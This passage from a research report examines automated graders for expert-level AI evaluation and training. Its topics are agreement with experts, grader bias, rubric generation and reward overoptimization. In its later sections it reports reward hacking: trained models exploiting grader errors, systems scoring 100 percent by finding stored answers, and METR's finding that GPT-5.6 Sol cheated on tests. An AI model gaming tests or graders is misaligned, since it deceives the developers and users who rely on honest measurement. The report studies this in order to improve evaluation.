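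Nagl and colleagues then applied the previous section's test of whether a grader can replace an expert, with a margin of 15 points. On human-written solutions, only GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 passed. Each met the standard against three of the five reviewers, just over the required half. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro met it against two, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.5-397B against at most one.

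They also ran a version of the test that uses the case author's grade as the reference. GPT-5.4-mini again passed against three of the five reviewers on human-written solutions, but against none on model-written ones. All six graders did worse on the model-written solutions. The correlation between GPT-5.4-mini's scores and the reviewers' average dropped from .76 to .64, and from .76 to .62 for the part of the rubric covering the correct result.

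The small sample could explain some of this. There were only 15 model-written solutions, and each reviewer had marked nine on average, far short of the 50 to 100 that the test usually requires, so even a good grader might have failed. The success on human work is no more certain, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of reviewers that GPT-5.4-mini could replace runs from 15 to 95 percent. The lower correlation doesn't depend on a threshold, but it also comes from just 15 solutions.

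The drop could plausibly be real. The strongest models often wrote more than 2,000 words and still earned no more than half marks for applying the law to the facts. Weaker models tended to produce well-organised arguments based on the wrong legal provisions. Good form and good reasoning probably go together more often in students' scripts, so a grader that relies partly on form would make fewer mistakes on them.

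### Grading a related model

A grader may also favour answers from its own model family. GDPval's automated grader, a version of GPT-5, agreed less with experts on work by capable OpenAI models than on work by other models. Patwardhan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models often prefer their own responses.

Lower agreement alone doesn't prove favouritism, because it doesn't show which way the grader erred. Experts also agreed with each other less about stronger models' work, which is harder to distinguish from a professional's. To isolate any bias, OpenAI would have to compare how often the grader and the experts preferred each model's work, and check whether the grader favoured OpenAI's models more than the experts did.

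Patwardhan and colleagues left 12 of the 220 tasks out of the agreement figures because the automated grader couldn't grade them reliably. It had no internet access, could run only Python code, lacked some fonts and handled sounds other than speech poorly. The 65.7 percent therefore covers only tasks that suited the grader.

The German study found little sign of favouritism towards related models. Nagl and colleagues ranked 12 AI systems with each of five other graders, and the rankings correlated at .92 to .97 with GPT-5.4-mini's. Graders from every company also agreed less with the experts on model-written work. These results make a large bias unlikely, but a grader could still add a few points to a related model's score without changing its rank.

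Singh and colleagues used an OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, to grade a Google benchmark so that the grader wouldn't favour Google's Gemini. They saw no sign that Luna favoured OpenAI either, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came last of the four models. This is weak evidence against bias, since an unbiased grader might have given Astra an even lower score. Experts could test for bias better by grading the four models' deliverables themselves, which would show whether Luna overrates Astra more than the others.

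In the Japanese study, the main grader, Qwen3.8-27B, graded its own answers and those of several related models. Hisada and colleagues regraded nine models with Gemini 3.8 Flash and found almost the same average effect from adapting the rubrics to Japan. This supports their main result but doesn't establish whether Qwen3.8-27B overrated its own answers or those of related models.

### Why matching the expert agreement level isn't enough

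Suppose a tax adviser scores answers out of 100. Her scores are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, with a standard deviation of 10 points around the right score. An automated grader is more consistent, with a standard deviation of only 6, but it gives every answer 8 points too many. The expected squared error of a single score is

$$b^2 + \sigma^2$$

where $b$ is the constant error and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the random error. For the adviser this is 0 + 100, and for the grader 64 + 36, which is also 100. If a second adviser marks the same answers, the grader's scores will be exactly as close to hers, on this measure, as the first adviser's are. The grader has reached the expert agreement level.

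Now average the scores of $n$ answers. The expected squared error of the average is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

With 100 answers, the adviser's average is typically off by 1 point, while the grader's is off by about 8. Grading another 10,000 answers would reduce the adviser's error, but the grader's would stay at about 8 points.

Real advisers can be consistently strict or lenient too. But a developer normally divides the work among several people, whose habits partly cancel, while a single automated grader marks everything. In the executive study, two experts often ordered the same answers differently, yet after about 100 questions the difference in the experts' average scores between every pair of neighbouring models in the ranking was significant at the 1 percent level. Averaging can't remove a bias that all the experts share, however.

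Singh and colleagues found that their grader passed 7.1 percent of the criteria that most experts had failed and failed 2.1 percent of those that most experts had passed. It sometimes gave credit when the right value appeared somewhere in the file but the model being graded had committed to a different one, or when a required label was missing. The two types of error partly offset each other, so the overall pass rate was only about one percentage point too high, even though some bad work received undeserved credit.

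The bias can be much larger, as in the Polish exam described earlier, where software gave high marks to judgments that the examiners had failed. It can also be close to zero. In the German study, GPT-5.4-mini's average score was within 0.01 points of the reviewers' average. Even so, its scores showed a benefit of about 16 points from working with AI, compared with about 14 in the reviewers' scores. Agreement statistics don't reveal such biases, so a developer has to measure them separately.

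The choice of comparison can also make a grader look better than it is. In the Japanese study, Hisada and colleagues compared the graders with a final verdict, reached after a review had settled two physicians' disputes, but compared the physicians only with each other. All nine grader configurations scored higher than the agreement between the physicians, who disagreed on 24.4 percent of the criteria they both marked. On a yes-or-no question, the final verdict must match one of two conflicting answers. If the review left the physicians' shared verdicts alone, they agreed with the final verdict on an average of about 88 percent of criteria. The best grader's kappa of 0.70 corresponds to roughly 85 percent agreement with that verdict.

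So when measured the same way as the graders, the physicians did slightly better. This comparison instead unfairly favors the physicians, because their verdicts helped determine the final one. A fair test would need a third physician who had no part in the review.

Finally, agreement between a grader and an expert doesn't reveal whether a criterion is wrong, since both can apply a wrong criterion in the same way. In one HealthBench conversation, a Brazilian user describes acute chest pain, and the rubric requires the answer to give Brazilian emergency numbers. Hisada and colleagues graded 54 answers to the Japanese translation, and none met that criterion. After physicians replaced the numbers with 119, Japan's emergency number, 48 of the answers met it.

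### Panels that make the same mistakes

Letting several automated graders vote can reduce errors if they make mistakes on different answers. The Japanese study doesn't report how often its graders misgraded the same answers, but its figures allow a rough estimate.

Qwen3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8 Flash each disagreed with the physicians' final verdict on about 15 percent of criteria. If their errors were independent, they would agree with each other on about 75 percent of criteria (0.85² + 0.15²), but they agreed on 86 percent. If the error rates were the same on both sets of answers, the two graders were both wrong on about 8 percent of criteria, compared with the 2 percent expected from independent errors. About half of each grader's errors were therefore shared, although the models come from different companies. In some of these cases, the physicians' verdict may have been wrong instead.

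Asking the same grader again would help even less. When Qwen graded the same answers twice against identical criteria, only 7.3 percent of its verdicts changed. If its errors had been independent between the two rounds, about 25 percent would have changed. This implies that roughly three-quarters of its mistakes recur, so repeated grading can remove only the rest.

These overlaps limit how much a panel can reduce errors. If three graders were each wrong 15 percent of the time and their errors were independent, their majority vote would be wrong 6 percent of the time. Suppose instead that the overlap comes from criteria that every grader gets wrong. Those would have to make up about 7 percent of all criteria to match the estimate above. The majority vote would then be wrong about 9 percent of the time, and adding more graders couldn't lower that below 7 percent.

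The German study supports the same conclusion. Its six graders came from five companies, but all of them agreed less with the experts on model-written solutions, so a panel of the six would probably have had the same weakness. A larger panel would not have helped in the Thai bar exam study either, because all 26 graders missed the minority reading.

### The case for replacing experts

The case for replacing expert graders with models is strongest where experts have already broken the work into factual criteria. In the DeepMind study, the grader's total scores for the deliverables correlated with the experts' at .966, even though it made errors on single criteria. In law and finance, two of the three graders agreed with an expert as well as another expert did. Developers are often comparing the automated grader with a single expert, who also makes mistakes, rather than with an ideal panel.

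Good graders needn't be expensive. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini because it cost less than GPT-4.1 and agreed with experts equally well. In the Japanese study, Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model that researchers can run on their own machines, scored highest with its reasoning mode switched off. Its balanced F1 stayed between 0.845 and 0.852 over three runs, and it did as well as Claude Opus 5.5. Letting it reason at length made its verdicts slightly worse.

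Expert grading costs far more than automated grading. In the executive study, one expert needed around five hours to assess six answers to one question, partly because the answers averaged 7,500 words. With two experts per question, the 413 questions took more than 4,000 hours. At Mercor's average of $111 an hour, that would cost about $460,000. A full MKA evaluation requires 14,284 verdicts for each model, and software can produce them in one pass.

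For a test like MKA, a developer could reasonably let software do the routine marking and have experts check a sample for errors that mostly go in one direction. There is much less evidence for handing over whole-deliverable comparisons or business decisions to software. For those, smaller samples can reduce the cost without replacing the experts. In the executive study, about 100 questions were enough to separate the six models, so the experts could have ranked them in roughly 1,000 hours.

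## Can an automated grader work without an expert's answer or rubric?

Most of the graders in the last section worked from a reference answer or rubric that an expert had written. Writing these keys took 3,000 of the 3,125 expert hours in the plan for 1,000 tax questions. A developer could save those hours by letting the grader rely on its own knowledge, or by having it answer each question first and use that answer as the key.

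### Questions the grader can't answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested both options in *No Free Labels*. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, which took about an hour per question including verification. One question is how a two-year telephone lease affects the 2023 accounts. The lease starts on 1 April 2023, with $3,000 due at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year. The expert spreads the $21,000 total evenly, at $10,500 a year, and charges nine months of that, $7,875, to 2023. A grader that counted payments instead of expenses would mark $3,000 as correct.

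The team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, which came with reference answers written by GPT-4. They corrected 15 of these answers, which were wrong or reached the right result through invalid reasoning. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people who could see the correct answer marked each of the 1,200 responses. The professionals who had written the finance questions marked the responses to them. Markers counted a response as incorrect if it contained a single mistake. The team dropped the 14 percent of responses on which the markers reached no clear verdict.

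Five of the six models then graded responses, either by marking a single response as correct or incorrect or by picking the correct response from a pair. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Task for GPT-4o | No reference | Its own answer | Expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking from a pair, questions it had answered correctly | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
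| Picking from a pair, questions it had got wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Marking one response, questions it had answered correctly | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Marking one response, questions it had got wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

When GPT-4o used its own answers as the key, its kappa for pairs was 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the others. If it never declared a tie, a kappa of 0.16 would mean that it picked the correct response about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Using the expert's answer raised kappa to 0.83 on the questions it had missed. The other four graders showed the same pattern. Kappa for Phi-4, a smaller model from Microsoft, was 0.88 on questions it had answered correctly and −0.08, slightly worse than chance, on the others.

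A grader's own wrong answer is an especially bad answer key for its own responses, because models tend to repeat their mistakes. On average, the graders passed more of their own wrong responses than of those written by others. This gap was widest when they had no reference answer or used their own, and smaller when they had an expert's answer.

The expert's answer could also make up for a weaker grader. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, agreed with the experts more closely when it had their answers than the much larger GPT-4o did without them.

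All of these graders date from 2024, and GPT-4o got only 68 percent of the finance questions right. A current model would probably get more of them right, so it would have trouble grading fewer of them. But developers look for training questions that their models often fail. A grader that is no stronger than the model being trained, or is the same model, as at DeepSeek, will often fail them too. A better grader therefore helps more when it grades a weaker model than when a developer is training its best one.

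### Checking an answer instead of writing one

An expert doesn't always have to write the reference answer. Krumdick and colleagues gave all five graders GPT-4o's answers as references, using only questions that human markers said it had answered correctly. Kappa was 0.61, compared with 0.69 with the experts' own answers and 0.46 with no reference. The uncertainty ranges for 0.61 and 0.69 overlap, so most of the benefit came from having a correct answer, regardless of who wrote it.

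This suggests a cheaper procedure, in which a model drafts every answer and an expert writes new ones only where the draft is wrong. Suppose writing an answer takes an hour and checking one takes 20 minutes. For 160 questions on which the model is right 68 percent of the time, checking would take 53 hours and replacing the 51 wrong answers another 51 hours. The total is 104 hours instead of 160. If $a$ is the share of drafts that are correct and $c$ is the checking time as a fraction of the writing time, the cost relative to writing everything is

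$$c + (1 - a)$$

The procedure saves time whenever $c$ is smaller than $a$. It fails when checking an answer means solving the problem again, as it can in research mathematics.

A carelessly checked answer key may be worse than none. When the team gave the graders references that people had deliberately made wrong, kappa fell to 0.21, less than half its value with no reference. It was 0.50 when the reference was a correct answer to an unrelated question. The graders apparently ignored irrelevant references but followed plausible wrong ones.

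### Removing the rubric

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) tested newer graders on 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. A strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, first extracted each question's official answer and scoring criteria from the exam documents, where the exam board had published them. Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, then each answered the questions at three levels of reasoning effort, producing six answer sheets. The same six combinations of model and effort level graded all six sheets three times, along with a blank sheet and a sheet of official answers.

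The answer being graded accounted for 95.6 percent of the variance in scores, and the choice of grader for 0.2 percent. The remaining 4.3 percent came from graders disagreeing about particular answers. The first share includes differences between easy and hard questions, which makes the other two look smaller. But each grader's average was also within about one point out of 100 of the group's. More reasoning effort raised the score of Luna's own answers from 79 to 93 points, but when graders used more effort, their marks changed by less than one point. The most expensive graders, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave almost the same scores as the others.

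On 12 of the questions, Lin then removed the rubric's criteria, followed by the official answer. With only the criteria removed, the graders' reliability was 0.89, practically unchanged from 0.88. (A reliability of 1 would mean that any grader could replace any other.) With both removed, reliability fell to 0.63 and the average score rose by about seven points. Reasoning effort also began to affect the scores. Graders that reasoned longer stayed closer to the scores they had given with the full rubric.

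The damage depended on whether the graders could work out the answer themselves. On a mathematics question, they separated the six writers as clearly as before. On questions they could check only against the official answer, the spread between writers shrank to about a third of its earlier size. This fits what Krumdick and colleagues found with older models.

The study can't show that the grades were right, because no person marked the answers. The official answers and the blank sheet test the grader only at the two ends of the scale, and most real answers fall between them.

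The finding that the criteria add nothing also rests on little evidence. Only five of the 12 questions had answers that differed enough in quality to be informative. Three others were essay questions for which the exam board publishes no official answer, and the graders gave all six writers' essays nearly the same marks with or without the criteria. Either the essays were equally good or the graders couldn't tell them apart. In the medical training experiment described earlier, replacing the reference answer with a rubric did produce a slightly better model.

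### Graders that overrule the key

A good answer key helps only if the grader follows it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers to simple factual questions with wrong ones and told 13 automated graders to judge by the reference. Each grader was given one response that matched the new reference and one that matched the original answer. It should have passed the first and failed the second, regardless of which it would have judged correct without the reference.

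Many graders didn't follow the new reference. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 98.5 to 49.8 percent when the new reference was a random answer of the same type. A grader that failed every response would score 50 percent, and the graders did roughly that. Their most common mistake was to reject a response that matched the new reference. The loss almost disappeared when the reference agreed with the grader's own answer, so the graders were able to do the task.

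Newer reasoning models did much better. GPT-5 lost no more than 2.8 points on any of the four question sets. Qwen3-30B lost up to 49 points, but its reasoning version lost at most 14. Size alone didn't help, since some larger models did worse than smaller ones from the same family.

Changing the instructions was less effective. Telling GPT-4o more firmly to follow the reference cut its loss on the science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step raised the loss to 66.2. Step-by-step reasoning did help when the wrong reference was plausible. Lee and colleagues tried these changes only on GPT-4o, so they may work differently on newer graders.

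A correct key can also contradict what a grader learned in training, so the problem could arise even though nobody would deliberately use a random answer as the key. If parliament abolished the deduction for work rooms last month, for example, the adviser's new answer of 0 would conflict with the old rule the grader had learned. The graders did follow the reference more often on facts that change quickly, perhaps because they had learned those facts less firmly. They might follow it less often when a long-standing rule suddenly changes.

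Graders can also be right to overrule the key, and Krumdick and colleagues saw some recognise that a key was wrong and mark the response correctly. Whether a developer should want this depends on how often the grader is wrong compared with the key. Suppose 50 of 1,000 keys are wrong, and the grader, working alone, would get 80 percent of the questions right, both where the key is right and where it is wrong. It would correctly dispute 40 bad keys but wrongly dispute 190 good ones, so only about a sixth of its disputes would be right. At 98 percent, it would correctly dispute 49 bad keys and wrongly dispute 19 good ones, so about 70 percent of its disputes would be right.

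A developer can have the grader flag questions where the key conflicts with its own judgment, and grade by the key until an expert decides. With the stronger grader, the expert would review about 70 questions instead of all 1,000 and still find nearly all the bad keys.

### Rubrics that models write

Models can also turn expert material into rubrics. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 615 questions from 238 business school cases. For each question, an automated process turned the solution in the instructor's notes into a checklist of equally weighted criteria. The team left out questions if the notes gave no explicit solution.

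Three people with experience grading at business schools checked part of the result. They wrote their own rubrics and graded the answers before seeing the automated versions. All of them rated the generated rubrics acceptable or mainly acceptable, and they gave 96 percent of the automated scores one of those two ratings. In 74 percent of cases, they thought the automated score was as good as their own or better.

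These figures come from only ten assignments. The correlation between the automated scores and the human ones was 0.54, so the annotators accepted many scores that differed from theirs. "Acceptable" is also a lower standard than "as good as an expert's". An annotator can approve every criterion on a list without noticing that an important one is missing, although writing a rubric first makes that less likely.

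*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) used a much smaller model for the same job: Qwen3-4B, which can run on an ordinary computer. The paper collected 2,756 medical cases from online communities where verified physicians answer questions. The model turned the physicians' advice into 16,702 criteria, including penalties for harmful or contradictory advice. Two physicians examined 292 criteria and judged 96 and 91 percent of them accurate and relevant. With about six criteria per case, 22 to 42 percent of cases would have at least one faulty criterion if the faults were spread at random.

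An automated grader using these rubrics gave scores that correlated with the physicians' at 0.54, compared with 0.26 for a grader that gave an overall score without them. With only 50 cases, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.31 to 0.71 for the first grader and from about −0.02 to 0.50 for the second. The physicians had also marked the answers against the generated criteria, which favours the grader that used the same list. A fairer test would compare both graders with physicians who judged the answers in their own way.

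In both projects, the model reorganised an expert's answer instead of having to determine what a good answer was. Nagl describes a Korean bar exam benchmark that also relied on experts' answers. A model generated the rubrics from expert solutions, and lawyers reviewed 27 percent of the rubrics. The automated scores correlated with lawyers' scores at about 0.8, falling to 0.7 on hard questions. Nagl also cites three studies to support the claim that model-generated rubrics are worse than expert ones.

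As Nagl points out, a solution lacks much of what a rubric needs, including how many points each step deserves, which other solutions are equally good and which errors are the most serious. Patel and colleagues weighted every criterion equally, so they didn't have to decide how many points each one deserved. Equal weighting may be harmless when the scores are only used to compare finished models, but it could matter a great deal in training.

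The tax question shows why. Suppose a model reads the adviser's worked answer and writes three equally weighted criteria: the figure of 1,350, the work-only rule and the warning about the brother's stay. The adviser's answer doesn't mention concealing the stay, so the model doesn't include a penalty for it. The four attempts from the first section would then get these rewards and advantages under GRPO.

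| Attempt | Reward, adviser's rubric | Advantage | Reward, generated rubric | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,350; states the rule; warns about the stay | 1.0 | +1.41 | 1.00 | +1.41 |
| 1,350; states the rule; no warning | 0.7 | +0.47 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 1,800; states the rule; no warning | 0.3 | −0.78 | 0.33 | −1.41 |
| 1,350; states the rule; advises her to hide the stay | 0.2 | −1.09 | 0.67 | 0 |

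The two rubrics agree on the best attempt, and an adviser might well call the generated one acceptable. But training on it would no longer discourage advice to conceal the stay. A generator that adds penalties, like the one Yan and colleagues used, might penalize that advice, but the size of the penalty would still be a guess at how serious the adviser considers the problem. Approval ratings and correlations can miss such an omission because it affects only the few answers that exploit it, but training on the rubric can make those answers common.

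### Facts and a fixed standard

An expert's text can supply facts that the grader lacks, and it can set a standard so that every answer is judged the same way. The experiments with missing references suggest that it helps mainly by supplying facts. GPT-4o needed the expert's answer most on questions it had got wrong, and a model's answer worked nearly as well once people had confirmed it. Lin's graders managed without an answer key on the mathematics question they could solve.

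A written reference also helped when the grader already knew the answer. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, its kappa for pairs rose from 0.78 without a reference to 0.86 with its own answer. That answer added nothing GPT-4o couldn't produce itself, but having it written down gave the model something stable to compare with. The expert's answer raised kappa further, to 0.92, perhaps because it was clearer or more complete.

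In law, where the standard is partly a matter of choice, a rubric can specify what a particular examiner wants. Nagl describes a study of 205 student scripts from four American law school exams, in which GPT-5's grades correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93 with the professor's rubric and 0.66 to 0.80 without it. In a study of 87 German scripts, a grading scheme improved GPT-5's agreement with human graders more than a sample solution did, and using both improved it most. The same materials reduced GPT-5.1's agreement with the human graders, so even a closely related model may not benefit.

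Using a rubric can also make grading less accurate. *JudgmentBench*, another study in Nagl's review, had lawyers assess answers that a model had written at three levels of quality. The lawyers' judgments had a correlation of 0.91 with the intended order when they compared answers in pairs, but only 0.15 when they scored them with a rubric. GPT-5.4 also matched the lawyers' ordering better when it compared pairs, but its correlation rose only from 0.20 to 0.38, so its ordering still differed considerably from theirs. These pairs were easier to judge than pairs would be in practice, because the researchers had prompted for three overall levels of quality and the answers differed in every respect at once.

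Graders can interpret even a shared rubric and reference answer differently. Patel and colleagues had three small models grade the same answers from three stronger models. All three graders ranked the stronger models in the same order overall, but their rankings were identical on only 35 percent of individual questions. Business questions require more interpretation than most of the exam questions in Lin's study, so a rubric and reference answer leave graders more room to disagree.

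Better models will need fewer facts from experts. A strong model can already work out the 1,350 and explain the work-only rule. But it can't deduce from tax law that the warning should earn 3 points or that advice to hide the stay should lose 5, because those are the adviser's decisions. A model could propose weights and apply them consistently, and the adviser could correct them instead of writing her own. If she doesn't review them, the model's choices become the standard, and close agreement between graders won't show whether she would have made the same ones.

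## What happens when a model is trained to please an automated grader?

Checking an automated grader against experts before training shows how well it grades the model's answers at that point. Training then makes high-scoring answers more common, whether they score well because they are right or because the grader overrates them.

Wrong answers can easily make up most of what an automated grader rewards. Suppose a model answers very hard tax questions correctly in only 1 percent of its attempts, and the grader passes 90 percent of right answers and 5 percent of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 are right, and the grader passes 90 of them. It also passes 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones. The grader's results match the experts' on 9,495 attempts, or 95 percent, but 495 of the 585 rewards, or 85 percent, go to wrong answers.

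If the model is right on a fraction $p$ of its attempts, and the grader passes a fraction $s$ of right answers and $f$ of wrong ones, the share of rewards that go to wrong answers is

$$\frac{(1-p)f}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

With the same grader, this share is 33 percent when the model succeeds on a tenth of its attempts and 5 percent when it succeeds on half. Bringing it down to 10 percent on the hard questions would require a grader that passes only about one in every thousand wrong answers.

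### Random errors and consistent ones

Those 495 undeserved rewards don't necessarily ruin the training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a grader's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise, and bias affects training very differently from noise.

If the grader passes 5 percent of wrong answers at random, a wrong attempt earns 0.05 on average and a right one 0.9. Training still favours right answers, though the noise slows it down. Now suppose the grader passes all wrong answers that quote the work-only rule word for word, and no others. If 5 percent of wrong answers quote the rule, the grader still agrees with the experts on 95 percent of wrong answers.

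The table shows how both cases change under an idealised form of training, which multiplies the probability of each kind of attempt by $m^r$ and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here $r$ is the average reward for that kind of attempt, and $m$ grows as training continues. The resulting probabilities are exactly optimal for a developer who maximises reward while penalising distance from the original model.

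| $m$ | Pass rate, consistent errors | True success, consistent errors | Agreement with experts, consistent errors | True success, random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before training) | 6% | 1.0% | 95% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 37% | 5.2% | 67% | 6.7% |
| 100 | 85% | 9.7% | 23% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 9.0% | 10% | 78% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.5% | 4.8% | 4% | 99.9% |

When the grader's errors are consistent, true success rises at first, because right answers and rule-quoting wrong answers both replace other kinds of answer. Once few others remain, the rule-quoting answers start to replace the right ones, because they always pass and right answers pass only nine times in ten. The grader doesn't change, but its agreement with the experts collapses because the model now gives mostly the kind of wrong answer that the grader can't recognise.

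A developer can't tell which of the two cases applies from an agreement figure measured before training. Reading the wrongly passed answers might show which one does, if they turn out to be alike, but a random sample of 200 attempts would contain only about ten of them.

### The gold score rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in language models. Tracking true quality throughout training would have taken too many human judgments, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

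They optimised in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the developer keeps the one the proxy scores highest. In both cases the gold score first rose and later fell, even as the proxy score kept going up. Two formulas fitted the gold score $R$ well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

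Here $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution of answers is from the original model's. The constant $\alpha$ reflects the early benefit of optimisation, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly the proxy's faults reduce that benefit. Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, so halving $\beta$ doubles both the distance at which the score peaks and the peak score itself. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

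Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to $n$ = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than guessing. Using four times as many new comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones did not help.

The gold model was itself a reward model, so the experiment leaves out any difference between that model's scores and what people want. Gao and colleagues considered the language models, which were versions of GPT-3, too weak to actively manipulate a grader, and warned that the formulas might fail for models that could. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without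 a separate reward model. That study used GPT-4's choices in place of the gold score.

### Training on rubrics

A rubric gives a reason for every point, but a model can still earn points it doesn't deserve. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific questions. A weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, assigned the rewards in some runs, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, assigned them in others. A panel of three leading models from different companies regraded the answers against the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

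Every 25 steps, the team counted the criteria that the model had just begun to get credit for but that all three panel members rejected.

| Training grader | Field | Agreement with panel before training | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
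| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The strong grader disagreed with the panel on only 8 percent of criteria before training, but the panel rejected about a fifth of the criteria that the grader newly credited during training. As in the tax example, the errors are concentrated among the verdicts that earn reward. The true shares of wrong credits are probably higher, because a credit counted as wrong only if the panel rejected it unanimously.

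The results split the same way on HealthBench, whose rubrics physicians wrote. The model trained with the weak grader reached its highest score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end. This also casts some doubt on the gains that Gunjal and colleagues reported using GPT-4o-mini as the grader.

The wrongly credited criteria fell into three groups of similar size. The grader accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, credited something the answer implied but never stated, or accepted an answer that was merely on the right topic. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. Some of that similarity could come from how the errors were described, because a model, GPT-5.4, wrote the descriptions that the team then grouped.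 The most common specific error, about a third of the total, was passing a criterion that required two things when the answer contained only one. Experts who follow PRBench's rule that each criterion should test only one thing give the grader fewer chances to make this error.

### Good marks for worse answers

A more accurate grader can't make up for something the rubric leaves out. When the panel compared answers using the medical rubrics, it preferred the model trained with the strong grader to the original model on 85.8 percent of questions. Without the rubrics, it preferred the original on 78.4 percent. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

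The answers had grown longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Over 90 percent of the weight in these rubrics went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9 percent to avoiding errors or unwanted content. After training, the model met 42.5 percent of the first kind of criteria, up from 27.6 percent, and slightly fewer of the second kind. Mahmoud and colleagues say that this is a correlation and that they haven't shown the lack of penalties to be the cause. But the panel's preference for the original is hard to explain by a known bias, because automated graders tend to favour long answers, as Nagl notes.

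Software generated the rubrics for these runs. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives the example of such a rubric that checked only whether an answer named the right capital city, so an answer with another factual error still got full reward. HealthBench's physicians made more use of penalties, which make up 22.5 percent of the weight in their rubrics, but they too mostly listed things to include.

None of this shows when *expert-judged* quality stopped following the reward, because no experts graded the successive versions of the model. The panel members agree with medical and scientific experts about as well as experts agree with each other, with a macro F1 of about 0.80. But as with any calibration, answers shaped by long training may fool the panel too. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only once in each configuration, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between runs.

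This kind of failure can happen even without changing a model's weights. In Wahi (2026), *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a model repeatedly rewrote the instructions for AI systems that reviewed contracts, keeping whichever version scored best. In one case, the systems scored 100 percent because they had found stored answers, although their true success rate was 68 percent. In another, a wrong label in the answer key led the rewriting model to delete correct compliance rules. The test sets had 9 to 100 cases, so the report is better evidence that such failures happen than of how often they do.

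### Eleven hours or 270?

When a model passes a test by exploiting it, somebody has to decide how to count the pass. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the length of the software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids.

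| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The model's behaviour is the same in every row, yet the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting cheating as failure, METR's usual practice, can underrate a model that might have solved the task honestly. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the longest tasks. Counting them as successes mixes the ability to beat the test into a measurement of programming ability. Undetected cheating counts as success in all three rows.

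METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied instead on other test results and the long-term trend to judge that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

Developers face the same choice in training, where the consequences are larger. If they let a cheating attempt keep its reward, the model learns to cheat. If they discard the attempt, the model learns nothing from it. If they penalise it, the model may learn either to stop cheating or to avoid detection.

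### What expert labels during training can fix

The obvious remedy is to have experts keep checking the model's answers during training. They can save time by reading only the attempts that the grader passed, because those are the ones that training reinforces. On the hard tax questions, reading 200 such attempts would show that about 85 percent were wrong, give or take five points. At 15 minutes each, that takes 50 hours. Ten checks during a run would take 500 hours, compared with 3,125 for the plan of answer keys and calibration described earlier. Experts still have to spot the errors, which gets harder if training also makes wrong answers more convincing.

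Finding the errors doesn't repair the grader. When the grader is a reward model, the developer can train a new one on fresh comparisons at regular intervals. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. If the language model covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, each with a new reward model, the final gold score rises by

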